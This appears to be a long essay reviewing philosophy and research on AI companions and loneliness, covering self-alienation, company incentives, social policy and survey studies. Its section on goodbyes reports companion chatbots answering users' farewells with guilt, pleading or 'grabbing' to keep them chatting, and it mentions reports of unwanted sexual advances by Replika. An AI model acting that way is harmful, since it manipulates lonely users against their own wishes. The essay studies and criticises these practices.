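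The trial would also need to be large. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,600 people in each to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, the size of the drop in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. Repeated measurements would reduce that number, but dropout over several months would raise it.

Researchers would also have to ask whom people were seeing. Ruth would probably be better off if she gave up her companion and spent the extra three hours with close friends. But if she spent them with a brother who bullies her, the companion had been displacing human contact she was better off without.

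## Whether relief can alienate people from themselves

An AI companion could leave someone's friendships exactly as they were and still change how that person relates to their own feelings and desires. This is the worry about self-alienation, and it could come true in any of these ways:

- A user stops feeling lonely although their situation still warrants loneliness.
- A user believes that nobody is there but feels cared for anyway.
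- A user keeps wanting the companion but wishes they didn't.

Each can happen without the others, so each needs its own argument and its own evidence.

### Two men in New Jersey

Elliott explained the worry about lost feelings to the President's Council on Bioethics with an example from the novelist Walker Percy. Two men in Short Hills, New Jersey, both have rewarding jobs and good relationships. One feels good and at home in his life, while the other feels bad and homeless. Percy asks which of them is sick and which is better off.

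Elliott said that a psychiatrist with a depression questionnaire would have no doubt that the contented man was better off. Percy doubts it because he thinks some situations call for alienation, guilt or shame. The psychiatrist sees the man as a patient with a problem, but Percy thinks he is in a predicament, partly because he has learned to judge his life by his mood, his body and his bank account. A pill might lift his mood, but it wouldn't change how he judges his life.

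Elliott thought it reasonable for the unhappy man to want the pill. He also left open whether antidepressants dull alienation. Some people argue that antidepressants help an unhappy person take charge of his life, but there are reports of apathy and emotional blunting in some patients.

Agreeing with Percy requires a fairly dim view of suburban life. The critics have a stronger case when it comes to loneliness. Suppose Arthur and Neil are widowers on the same street, and neither has had a close friend since his wife died. Arthur is lonely. Neil talks to an AI companion every evening and no longer minds. Neil would score as less lonely on the UCLA scale, but Arthur's feelings seem to match his life more closely than Neil's match his. This would be true even if Arthur's loneliness never led him to phone anyone, so the objection doesn't depend on the signal view.

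The Council developed the same idea in its 2003 report, *Beyond Therapy*. It argued that emotions should fit what happens to people, and used St Augustine's grief for his mother as an example. If a drug had spared him much of the pain, he might have given her less significance than she deserved. But the Council saw nothing noble in crippling despair, and it accepted that drugs can help ill people respond to events more fittingly.

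### Reasons to feel bad and reasons to feel better

*Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills* (Kahane, 2011) explains what is right in this worry by separating two kinds of reason. Hedonic reasons are reasons to feel good and avoid feeling bad, such as the reason to take a painkiller. Affective reasons are reasons to feel a particular emotion because of how things are, such as the reason to grieve after a death. Kahane thinks we usually put affective reasons first when the two conflict. If a nice holiday could prevent someone from grieving for a person they loved, few of us would think it right to go.

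Kahane therefore concedes a good deal to Elliott. It seems wrong to him for a man who has lost his job to take a pill that removes most of his misery, if that misery is in proportion to the loss. But he denies that this is a good objection to mood enhancers in general. People's usual mood depends heavily on inborn temperament, and most people return to it surprisingly soon even after a bereavement, so their feelings already often fail to fit the facts. He also thinks people have more reason, overall, to dwell on what is good than on what is bad. A pill that cheers up a gloomy person may therefore bring their feelings closer to what they should be.

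The point about temperament is weaker for loneliness than for most troubles. Kahane himself notes that close relationships seem to have a lasting effect on how people feel, which suggests that feelings here depend partly on people's actual circumstances.

Kahane distinguishes in passing between having an emotion and feeling it, which supports a better defence of AI companions. Someone can be angry with a colleague all week without feeling angry at every moment. *Loneliness and the Emotional Experience of Absence* (Roberts and Krueger, 2020) makes the same point about loneliness, which can last for years but hurts only in bouts. If Arthur talked to a companion after supper and felt better until bedtime, he would still be lonely and know what he was missing. He would lose the emotion only if the relief lasted and spread to the rest of his life, as Neil's has.

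### When loneliness fits, and for how long

Lewis (2026) argues in *What is togetherness and why is it good?* that loneliness is a fitting response to a life that lacks relationships with "togetherness", meaning a shared sense of what is meaningful. He describes two amateur musicians who have played together since their youth. Each notices when the other plays unusually well, and they nearly always agree about a new piece. Their relationship has togetherness only if each is aware that the other sees what he sees. Lewis thinks loneliness would be fitting for a musician without such a friend, even if he had plenty of love from other people.

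An AI companion can make apt remarks about a piece of music, but if it isn't aware of anything, it can't share the experience in Lewis's sense. Loneliness would therefore still be a fitting response to Neil's life, however good his evenings are.

But Lewis adds that an emotion can be fitting even if the person lacks overall reason to feel it. He claims only that loneliness would be understandable if Neil felt it. On this view, Neil makes no mistake by not feeling lonely, but he would be wrong to conclude that nothing was missing from his life.

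Kahane thinks grief can go on longer than is reasonable. A limit for loneliness is harder to set, because Neil lacks a close friend this year as much as he did last year. If he had to feel lonely for as long as loneliness fitted, he might have to be miserable until he died. That is hard to believe, and Kahane suggests that beyond some level of suffering we may stop giving priority to whether an emotion fits. It seems enough that Neil remembers that he lacks a close friend and would still welcome one.

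Relieving loneliness doesn't cut people off from their situation when the feeling misrepresents that situation. The nurse who chats at 3 a.m. may have close friends who are asleep, and Martin, the office worker, feels rejected by a colleague who was only late for a meeting. At the same Council hearing, Kramer suggested that low mood may once have stopped people from wasting energy when food was scarce, but that we needn't put up with such signals when they are no longer accurate.

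### When the wish for company fades

Roberts and Krueger describe a lonely person as wanting things like affection, trust or shared jokes and feeling that they are out of reach. Loneliness can therefore end simply because the person no longer wants company.

Roberts and Krueger discuss someone who has been lonely for so long that she has stopped wanting company. She may have accepted living alone, in which case there is nothing to cure. But she may have become emotionally flat, so that friendly people no longer make her want to talk and she doesn't think of going out. They count this second condition as a form of chronic loneliness. It is also the clearest case of self-alienation, because she has lost desires that once mattered to her and doesn't notice that they are gone.

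If a companion had this effect on Neil, it would be a serious harm, even though his loneliness score might improve. But Roberts and Krueger describe the effects of long isolation, not of chatbots. If anything, Guingrich and Graziano's Replika users for a while wanted company more.

Loneliness can itself cut people off from who they are. Roberts and Krueger point out that nobody can be a loyal friend or the life of the party alone. Jakubowski (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Liberatory Possibilities of Antidepressant Therapy*, makes a similar case for antidepressants. She argues against Elliott that relief can restore people's ability to reflect on and change their lives. She adds that no pill can remove the deeper alienation Elliott cares about, because it comes from the human condition. Her argument misses part of his point, since someone may be able to reflect but never feel the unease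 that would make them do it.

### Knowing that nobody is there

Many users' feelings about their companion don't match their beliefs about it. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) discusses Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she didn't believe he was real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". *All the Lonely People*, a 2025 essay by the researchers Livia Garofalo and Briana Vecchione (unconnected with the review of the same name), reports that their interviewees often began by saying they knew the chatbot wasn't real, then spoke tenderly of the relief it gave them.

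Voinea and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When children play doctor, a cup can be a stethoscope, and everyone in the game treats it as one. Walton thinks novels and films work similarly. Someone watching a horror film about snakes feels afraid because she imagines the snakes are dangerous, even though she doesn't believe anyone is at risk. A companion's messages can likewise support a game in which somebody cares about the user.

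If this is right, a gap between belief and feeling needn't alienate anyone from themselves. The woman at the horror film understands why she is afraid, and she stays in her seat because she still believes she is safe. Similarly, a user can feel cared for in the evening and still plan the next day on the belief that nobody was caring for them.

A conversation with a companion is harder to keep separate from real life than a novel is, though. A novelist decides what happens in a novel, but users make up the story with the chatbot and bring their own lives into it. Ayrin told Leo about her sexual fantasies, and the chatbot built on them by inventing two other lovers for him. According to a study by Roberts, described in the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, chatbots, unlike novels, can discuss today's news while playing a likeable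 character, and so may persuade people of things that are false.

Roberts also thinks make-believe explains why people have few qualms about wiping a chatbot's memory. That can't be true of everyone, given how upset many users were when Luka changed Replika. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues more generally that the comparison with fiction doesn't resolve worries about dependency or exploitation. This seems right, since even ordinary fiction can do harm. Voinea and colleagues mention reports that suicides among young men rose after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself.

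The conflict that Leuenberger warns of, between belief and experience, harms users when feelings that belong to the make-believe affect their real decisions. Suppose Neil knows that his companion can't be hurt, but leaves his niece's birthday party early because he feels bad about keeping the companion waiting. He has acted on a feeling he would dismiss if he stopped to think. The conflict does little harm if it neither troubles users nor changes what they do.

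### Feeling recognised

Jacobs (2024), in *Digital loneliness*, thinks the comfort is deceptive even for users who know what a companion is. Drawing on the philosopher Axel Honneth, she treats loneliness as a symptom of something wrong in how people recognise one another. Others may ignore someone, or value him only for his usefulness. He needs empathy, respect and understanding from people to whom he can give the same. A companion creates the illusion of this with nobody behind it, so the user is "connected, but alone" and is talking to himself. Jacobs fears that people who become very attached to a companion may forget how much they need others, including the less pleasant parts of dealing with them.

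But talking to oneself isn't necessarily alienating. One of Garofalo and Vecchione's interviewees could talk to a chatbot almost without stopping, and said that it "helped to dissect and pick my own brain". This person seems to have become more familiar with their own thoughts, as a diarist might. Garofalo and Vecchione do worry that such conversations can come to echo what the user already believes, as Carol's did.

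Jacobs accepts that some users feel so fulfilled that they are no longer lonely, and that chronically lonely people might practise conversation with a companion. She suggests using one for a limited time, like a cast on a broken bone. Her larger claim is that companions reproduce loneliness instead of reducing it, but she offers no measurements of users and says that the link with chronic loneliness needs empirical research. Of the studies so far, Folk and Dunn's surveys support her on only one of their two measures.

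### Wanting a companion and wishing not to

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about other desires. He imagines two addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict also wants to stay off the drug, and wants that desire to be the one he acts on. When the craving wins, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The willing addict identifies with his craving, in Frankfurt's terms. He is happy to have it and would try to renew it if it faded.

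In Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people came to want the AI more while liking it less. This doesn't show that they were unwilling addicts, because people can want something more than they enjoy it without wishing they didn't want it. The trial didn't measure whether participants had that wish.

Suppose Ruth enjoys her companion less than she did at first, but is sad when a conversation ends and has no wish to change. She might feel the same about an old friend. Ines deletes the app on Sunday, reinstalls it on Tuesday and is annoyed with herself each time. Only Ines is alienated from her desire in Frankfurt's sense. She might be alienated from it even if she enjoyed every conversation, because people can dislike being drawn to something they enjoy.

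Some of the people Garofalo and Vecchione interviewed would have preferred a close friend or a professional, but felt they could get neither. One was turning to ChatGPT "more and more", and blamed the loneliness of life in the United States. This is sad, but it isn't what Frankfurt describes. Someone who takes the bus because she can't afford a car would prefer to drive, but she doesn't wish to lose her desire to catch the bus. These users may likewise be making the best of what they have.

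The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's test in 1975, arguing that a second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the whole person wants. If a man wants to stop using a companion only because his brother would laugh at him, his wish to stop may be less his own than his wish to continue. A willing addict also passes the test, even if the drug is ruining his life. The test can show that a desire feels foreign to someone, but not whether acting on it is good for them.

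### What users could ask themselves

Many people who feel close to an AI companion know quite well what it is, so the gap between belief and feeling probably affects most of them. For most, it is probably about as harmless as crying at a film. A user could check whether it is harmless in their own case by asking, "Have I done anything this month that makes sense only if somebody is there?" Neil's birthday party is an example of such behavior.

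Far fewer people can have lost a fitting emotion, because that requires both lasting relief and a life without close relationships. Most young people in Gallup's survey had a strong in-person friendship, and the longer trials found little lasting relief. Isolated older people like Neil are more at risk. He could ask himself whether he would be pleased if a neighbour invited him to supper. If so, he still wants company, even if he seldom misses it. If not, he could ask whether he is content alone or has stopped caring about most things.

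Nobody has measured how many users wish they didn't want an AI companion. Someone who suspects they feel this way could imagine waking up with no urge to open the app. If they would be glad, they have a reason to cut down, even if the conversations do make them feel better. Someone who would be sorry to lose the urge identifies with the desire, though they may still want to check what they lose by acting on it.

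Discussing the answers with someone else would also help. Jacobs thinks attachment to a companion needn't weaken people's control over their lives as long as they stay in touch with reality and keep reasoning with others. But many users keep this part of their lives private, and Garofalo and Vecchione were often the first people their participants had told.

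## Social causes of loneliness and the companies that sell relief

AI companions could be good for each person who uses them and still be bad for lonely people as a group. Charles Krauthammer, a columnist and former psychiatrist, raised a similar possibility about antidepressants at the President's Council on Bioethics. He said he would not refuse Prozac to a melancholy person who wanted to feel better. But he thought the results would be catastrophic if a whole society dealt with grief by taking a pill, citing the public mourning after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

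The worry is that private relief from loneliness will take the place of reform. A town might close its day centre and stop its evening buses, leaving several hundred older residents lonelier. If they all get AI companions and feel better, the council may never reopen the day centre.

### From one person's symptom to a whole society's

The complaint about treating a symptom and not its cause can be extended to society as follows:

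1. Much loneliness comes from how people live, work and age, for instance from long working hours or a lack of places to meet.
2. Governments, employers and communities could change these conditions.
3. They are more likely to do so while lonely people are visibly unhappy.
4. AI companions make lonely people less unhappy, or give governments an excuse not to act.
5. Lonely people would gain more from reform than they gain from relief.
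6. So lonely people as a group would be better off without AI companions.

Social conditions probably cause a good deal of loneliness. For instance, the recent decline in how much people talk each day was too fast for inherited temperament to explain, though talking less isn't the same as being lonelier. Some evidence suggests that organised social activities reduce loneliness, but it comes from small programmes, not from reforms like shorter working hours. These questions are mostly factual, though weighing reform against relief also takes a value judgment.

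No one has tested whether lonely people's distress leads to reform, or whether AI companions weaken the pressure for it. People who have been lonely for years tend to withdraw, so they may not make good campaigners. Relief also doesn't always make people less critical of society. One person in Garofalo and Vecchione's *All the Lonely People* was turning to ChatGPT more and more, but still complained that American life is unfulfilling, however much money you make, because "there's no real human interaction".

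Other people fear that relief will make society complacent. According to *A bridge, not a destination*, some YouTube commenters compared AI therapy to social media and worried that it would work just well enough to stop people looking for something better. These comments do not show that AI therapy has this effect.

Companions might also weaken the pressure for reform by improving loneliness statistics. If a government judged its progress only by loneliness surveys, the results could improve even if older people saw others no more often than before. It could avoid this mistake by also measuring social isolation.

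### Companions as public policy

According to *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, ageing departments in 21 US states have already given more than 20,000 furry robot pets to lonely older people. Jacobs writes that industry in Japan is investing millions in robots to make up for a shortage of nursing staff.

Sparrow, who criticised robot dogs in 2002, objects to this kind of policy in *Against Imaginary Friends*. Monash University's *AI imaginary friends no substitute for human connection* (2026) quotes him as saying that a companion might make someone feel less lonely briefly but "doesn't change the fact that they're still alone". He thinks offering companions instead of real reform "lets governments off the hook". Sparrow and his co-authors also object that companions can't provide touch or practical help, and that companies could manipulate lonely people using what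 they confide.

That someone is still alone is no objection to relieving their loneliness, as long as nobody assumes that the relief has ended their isolation.

Sparrow also says that every interaction an older person has with a robot is one less opportunity to interact with a human. Whether this is true depends on what would have happened without the robot. A care-home resident who talks to a robot at midnight loses no human contact if no member of staff was free to sit with her, but she does if the manager sees how well she gets on with the robot and cuts the evening shift. A home could check by comparing the hours staff spend with residents before and after the robots arrive.

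Sparrow and his co-authors call it disrespectful to design social robots for eldercare, and he argues that nobody would think such companions desirable for younger people. Yet many young people choose to use AI companions. A better objection is that older people may have less choice. A student can delete an app and meet her friends, while an older person may get a robot because the council has stopped sending a visitor.

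An earlier article by Jecker, Sparrow and colleagues, *Digital Humans to Combat Loneliness and Social Isolation* (2024), is more even-handed. It considers the evidence and arguments for and against using AI agents as companions for lonely and isolated people, and defends public health policies that respond to concerns about replacing humans, inferior relationships, algorithmic bias, distributive justice and data privacy.

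Some of these concerns become more serious when a government provides the companion. If a council sent human visitors to some residents and chatbots to others, it would have to justify who got which. A resident who relies on the council for meals and care may also feel unable to refuse a device that records her conversations.

*Caring for the lonely* argues for social prescribing, in which health workers refer lonely people to activities such as a walking group. It argues that lonely people need to belong to a community that cares about them, and to know that they belong. On this view, a policy should be effective, but it matters more that it expresses care and that lonely people see it that way. A robot sent by post could reduce loneliness and still fail to show people that anyone cares about them. But a caring policy that leaves people just as lonely doesn't seem better than an impersonal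 one that helps, so effectiveness may deserve more weight than the paper gives it.

### Cruel companionship

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, put more of the blame on companies. They argue that governments have cut back on mental health services and community life, and that businesses have moved into the gap. These businesses present loneliness as a private problem that each person can solve by buying something, which draws attention away from its social causes.

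The title adapts a phrase from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant. "Cruel optimism" is attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in the way of it, such as a dream of success that keeps someone in an exhausting job. Muldoon and Parke think an AI companion can be cruel in this sense because it promises a mutual relationship that it can't provide. They describe three ways this happens:

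- Constant affirmation encourages users to share more and become more attached, until they find it hard to leave.
- The company has nearly all the power. It can change the companion's personality or start charging for a feature, while only the user can get hurt.
- Users may stop practising the skills that human relationships require, and stop looking for human company.

Muldoon and Parke rely on Berlant's theory, other researchers' studies and the companies' marketing. They reproduce two Replika advertisements and say Luka has explicitly targeted lonely men and people who experienced childhood trauma. They also cite an analysis of app-store reviews that found about 800 complaints of unwanted sexual advances by Replika, sometimes after the user had told it to stop.

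This is good evidence of how some companies sell companions and of some users' bad experiences. It doesn't show how common those experiences are, because people with a complaint are more likely to write a review. Muldoon and Parke also didn't follow any users to see whether they became lonelier or gave up on other people. They accept that these dynamics don't affect everyone, and describe them as a risk built into the products. But they also call attachments to AI companions "inherently unsatisfying", and advertisements can't establish that claim because it is about users' experience.

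### How a company profits when users stay

Muldoon and Parke's strongest point is that the company's incentives can conflict with its users' goal of being less lonely, because it earns more if they keep using the product. A user who makes three good friends and deletes the app has met that goal, but the company has lost a customer. Muldoon and Parke call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox".

The strength of the conflict depends on how the company makes money. With a flat monthly subscription, it earns nothing directly from an extra hour of conversation and has to pay for the computing, so it benefits only if the habit makes the user more likely to renew or buy extras. With advertising, it can earn something from every extra hour.

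Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and could earn five times as much with advertising like that on social media. Someone who talks to a companion for five and a half hours a week would then bring in about $43 a year instead of about $9. With so little income per user, a company has good reason to seek many users and long conversations.

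A conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone has acted badly. A therapist paid by the session also loses income when a client recovers, but professional standards limit how she can respond, and a reputation for helping people brings her new clients. Companion companies also have some reason to please their users. The danger is greatest when what keeps people talking doesn't help them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* gives the example of XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement.

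### Saying goodbye to a companion

The end of a conversation is a good place to look for this conflict, because the user has just said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps responded to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

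Researchers judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4%. A sixth app, the wellness app Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the user was hurting the companion, or described the companion physically holding the user back.

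In an experiment with 1,161 people, the researchers tested whether such replies keep people chatting. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the five manipulative replies or a neutral one slightly different from the first experiment's, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

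| Reply to the user's goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| It exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

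The researchers report that manipulation increased the number of messages by up to 14 times, but from a low baseline, since people who got a neutral reply sent hardly any. Even the most effective reply kept people for only about 80 seconds longer.

More worryingly, statistical analysis suggested that they stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, as if they didn't want to hurt the companion's feelings. In another experiment, people who heard that the companion had one more thing to say were more curious than those who got a neutral reply, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing.

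Competition may not stop companions from manipulating users into staying. Users disliked companions that grabbed them or pleaded with them, so a company has some reason to remove those replies. But the promise of one more thing kept people longest and didn't significantly increase their desire to quit. In a 2026 talk about this research, De Freitas reported that such appeals to curiosity had less effect on people who thought the companion was trying to manipulate them.

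The study doesn't show that companies planned this. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies came from developers' instructions or from how the models were trained. Users also create many of the characters on Character.AI, and may have written some of them to be clingy. The business model doesn't fully explain the results either, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but Chai had the lowest rate of the five.

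A company may be responsible for chatbot replies it didn't plan. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea and colleagues argue that companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because they can monitor how people use a chatbot and still have some control over it after release. A company that tracks how long people stay could also check what its companions say when people try to leave.

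*LLM friends are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) goes further and calls AI friends hostile, meaning that they undermine users' overall interests while serving those of the company behind them. The goodbye study only partly supports this. It shows that some replies work against what a user wants at that moment, but a lonely user might get a clingy reply to a goodbye and still be better off overall for having had the conversation.

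### How drug makers widened their market

Elliott made a similar complaint about antidepressants. He told the Council that drug companies didn't invent depression or social phobia, and that the right drugs help some people. But no blood test shows where an illness ends and ordinary unhappiness begins, so companies can stretch a diagnosis to cover more people. Kramer called this "diagnostic bracket creep". By 2002, regulators had approved drugs like Prozac for five conditions besides depression. The maker of Paxil spent over $91 million in one year advertising it to the public, more than Nike spent on its top shoes.

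A companion company can widen its market more easily because its customers don't need a diagnosis or prescription. It only has to persuade people that they want more company than they have. UnHerd reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that the average American has fewer than three friends and "demand for meaningfully more". He was discussing plans for AI friends, though Baggot (2025) notes that he didn't present them as a complete replacement for human relationships.

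Such marketing could create some of the loneliness it offers to relieve. A contented man with two friends may become lonely if advertisements convince him he should have ten. Nobody has shown that companion advertising has this effect. As with depression, many people were already suffering before companies began marketing relief.

### Relief while waiting for reform

Even if companions weaken the pressure for reform, that doesn't mean a lonely person should do without one. If Neil, the widower, deleted his companion, he might be miserable every evening, and his council wouldn't notice. It would also be wrong to keep people lonely for the sake of a cause, just as it would be wrong to refuse injured factory workers painkillers so that they stay angry about safety.

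The social argument therefore applies mainly to governments, which can address the causes of loneliness and whose decisions affect thousands of people at once. Murali Doraiswamy, a professor of psychiatry quoted in Duke Today's *Could AI-powered Robot "Companions" Combat Human Loneliness?* (2023), says the evidence favours a real friend. But he thinks robots are a solution for millions of isolated people who have no alternative, "until society prioritizes social connectedness and eldercare". Sparrow fears that society will never do so if robots are available. A government could guard against that by paying for robots only alongside human visits and from a separate budget.

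Families face a similar choice on a smaller scale. *Why visiting one's ageing mother is not enough* criticises a "human companionship bias", the assumption that only human company is an appropriate protection against loneliness. It argues that adult children may sometimes have a duty to help a parent get a pet or a social robot. A daughter who visits on Sundays and buys her mother a robot for the rest of the week hasn't excused anyone from their responsibilities.

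The complaint about companies also applies only to specific practices. If an app pleads with users to stay, the company could remove the pleading and leave the comfort of the conversation intact. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* allows for this by comparing a companion both with having none and with having a better-designed one. A user can be better off than with no companion and still justifiably complain that the company could have treated them better.

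Flourish shows that an app can let users leave. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with both a social and a commercial purpose, and it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. But one example doesn't show that apps that let users leave can compete with the others, and lonely people can only choose from the apps on the market.

Kramer suggested that drug companies pay into a fund that an independent agency would use to test their products. Companies that sell AI companions could do the same. The testers could say goodbye to each app a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and check whether its users were less lonely a year later.

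## People with little prospect of human company

Most objections to AI companions assume that their users could have human company instead. If nobody else is available, a companion doesn't take time away from other people, and the relief it gives doesn't keep the user from finding friends. These objections are therefore hardest to defend for people who are housebound, bereaved, cognitively impaired or long isolated.

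These people lack company for different reasons, some more lasting than others. A housebound woman can still talk to people by phone. A widow may well make new friends, though none can replace her husband. Fear of rejection often holds back people who have been isolated for years, and therapy can reduce it. Advanced dementia is harder, because it doesn't improve and can make conversation difficult.

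*Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* looked at why 59 people had started using Replika. Four started because a physical health problem limited their mobility and left them short of company. Another user, a 22-year-old man, had been alone in hospital, so his isolation may have ended when he left.

### Bloom's exception

Bloom (2025), in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That’s a Problem*, makes an exception to his own argument that loneliness usefully pushes people towards one another. For some people, "especially the elderly or the cognitively impaired", he thinks it is a signal they can't act on, and so only makes them suffer. His reasoning can be set out as follows:

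1. Loneliness is painful, and its main use is to make people seek company.
2. Some people can't find company however hard they try.
3. So their loneliness hurts them without doing them any good.
4. So it is humane to relieve it, even with a chatbot.

For people with little prospect of human company, relief from an AI companion is like a painkiller in palliative care, which can't make a patient miss a cure when none exists. Critics who rely on the signal view should accept this exception because it follows from the same theory.

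Bloom adds that rich people can pay for company, but there aren't enough people or money to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener every day. The cognitive scientist Molly Crockett objects that people with a frightening diagnosis want care from other people, not advice from a chatbot. Bloom agrees that people often need a person, and sometimes just a hug, but replies that not everyone has those options. Without the chatbot, a patient with nobody to call would spend the night alone with the diagnosis.

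But Bloom words the exception too broadly. He says roughly half of Americans over sixty feel lonely, depending on how the question is phrased. Many of them can still join a club or ring an old colleague. Bennett also notes that younger people are currently lonelier than older people in the UK and the US. The exception should cover people who can't act on their loneliness, whatever their age.

A woman with dementia may not be able to keep in mind that her companion is a machine. Her relief still counts as a benefit, but she is less able to notice if the app manipulates her, so whoever chooses the app for her has to be more careful.

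### Who decides that someone has no prospects

Richard, a man in his sixties whom Bennett describes, would have seemed to fit Bloom's exception. He lived alone, had never married, had no children and had mild cognitive impairment. In the Alexa study, he called his niece. Valerie Jones, who led the study, said that the niece answered from her combine harvester and his face lit up. He had someone to talk to, but needed a device and some help using it. If the researchers had assumed he had nobody and offered him only a chatbot, he might never have made the call.

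Judging that someone has little prospect of company can make it true. Suppose a care manager decides that an old man has no such prospect and gets him an AI companion. She stops arranging his lift to the lunch club, and his neighbours hear that he is fine. A year later nobody visits him. The manager now seems to have been right, although her decision helped to isolate him.

People can be wrong about their own prospects too. Those who have been lonely for years often come to expect rejection, so a man's belief that nobody would want to know him may be a symptom of his loneliness. In the trial with older people who couldn't easily leave home, those who got help setting social goals became more connected, which they would have missed if they had assumed their situation couldn't change.

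Adults can use a chatbot without anyone first deciding that they have little prospect of human company. That judgement matters most when a family, care home or council offers an AI companion in place of human contact, which is the policy Sparrow fears. They should treat the judgement as a forecast that may be wrong, keep offering human contact, and ask again every few months. Someone they wrongly give up on may lose years of company, while someone they are too hopeful about turns down some invitations and still has the companion in the evening.

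### Lower well-being on Character.AI

The first large study of Character.AI users offers little sign that people who use companions for company are doing reasonably well, even compared with other people who have few friends. This is a problem for defenders, because these users should be doing better if companions make up for missing friends.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Participants answered six questions about their well-being on a scale from 1 to 7 and reported how many relatives and how many friends they could talk to about private matters.

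The researchers identified companionship use in three ways. The table shows how each measure was linked to well-being among people who used the chatbots with equal intensity.

| Measure of companionship use | How common it was | Link with well-being (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship was the main reason for use | 11.8% of users | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
| The user described the chatbot as, for instance, a friend or partner | 51.0% of users | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
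| Share of donated chats that were about companionship | 237 users donated chats | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) |

The −0.48 appears to be about half a point on the seven-point scale. The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots more intensively or confided in them more, but only when the researchers relied on people's stated main reason.

People with fewer confidants were slightly more likely to turn to AI mainly for companionship, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation fewer. Their well-being was also considerably lower, by about half a point per standard deviation.

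In the Stanford study's published results, the link between using AI for companionship and well-being did not differ significantly with the size of people's social networks (an interaction of 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.28). A further test ruled out a difference as large as the researchers had decided would matter. These results don't support the university's own news report, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which links intense use to poor well-being among people with small networks, especially those who came for companionship.

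More intense chatbot use, for any purpose, was linked to higher well-being, and the link was stronger for people with smaller social networks, which is the opposite of the pattern in the news report. On the published coefficients, each extra unit of intensity went with about 0.36 points higher well-being for people one standard deviation below the average network size, and about 0.14 points for people one standard deviation above it. Zhang and colleagues emphasise another reading of the same numbers, that friends and family made less difference to the well-being of heavy users. Neither reading shows that chatbots harm isolated people more than others.

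The study also can't show that companionship use lowers anyone's well-being, because it surveyed people only once and unhappy people may go looking for company. This is especially likely to matter because three of the six well-being questions are about loneliness, support from other people and a sense of belonging, according to the journal's supplement, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). Someone who opened Character.AI because she was lonely would have had a low score before her first message. The year-long follow-up by Zhang and colleagues could not establish whether companionship use or low well-being came first either.

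Everyone in the study used Character.AI, so it compares people who came for companionship with people who came for other reasons, such as fun. To learn whether a companion helps people with no friends, researchers would have to compare those who use one with equally friendless people who don't. The study is still evidence against the idea that companions fully make up for a lack of friends, because people with few confidants were worse off even when they used Character.AI for company.

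Users' accounts in the supplement differ widely. One user felt they had gained a friend "even after losing someone like that", while another wrote that the chatbots had made them stop making friends and become very lonely.

### Students who said Replika stopped suicidal thoughts

The most serious benefit users report is that a companion kept them alive. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. This is probably the study Weijers cited on RNZ. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), all had used the app for at least a month and 90% reported loneliness. Thirty of them, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts.

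These students brought this up without being asked, so they weren't just agreeing with a leading question, and others may have had the same experience without mentioning it. But each had to guess what would have happened without Replika, and suicidal thoughts can also pass for other reasons. The survey was also unlikely to reach people the app had left worse off, since they may have stopped using it or died. The 3% is therefore not an estimate of lives saved, and it can't be weighed against deaths the survey couldn't count. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) notes that users' recollections can be biased and miss long-term effects.

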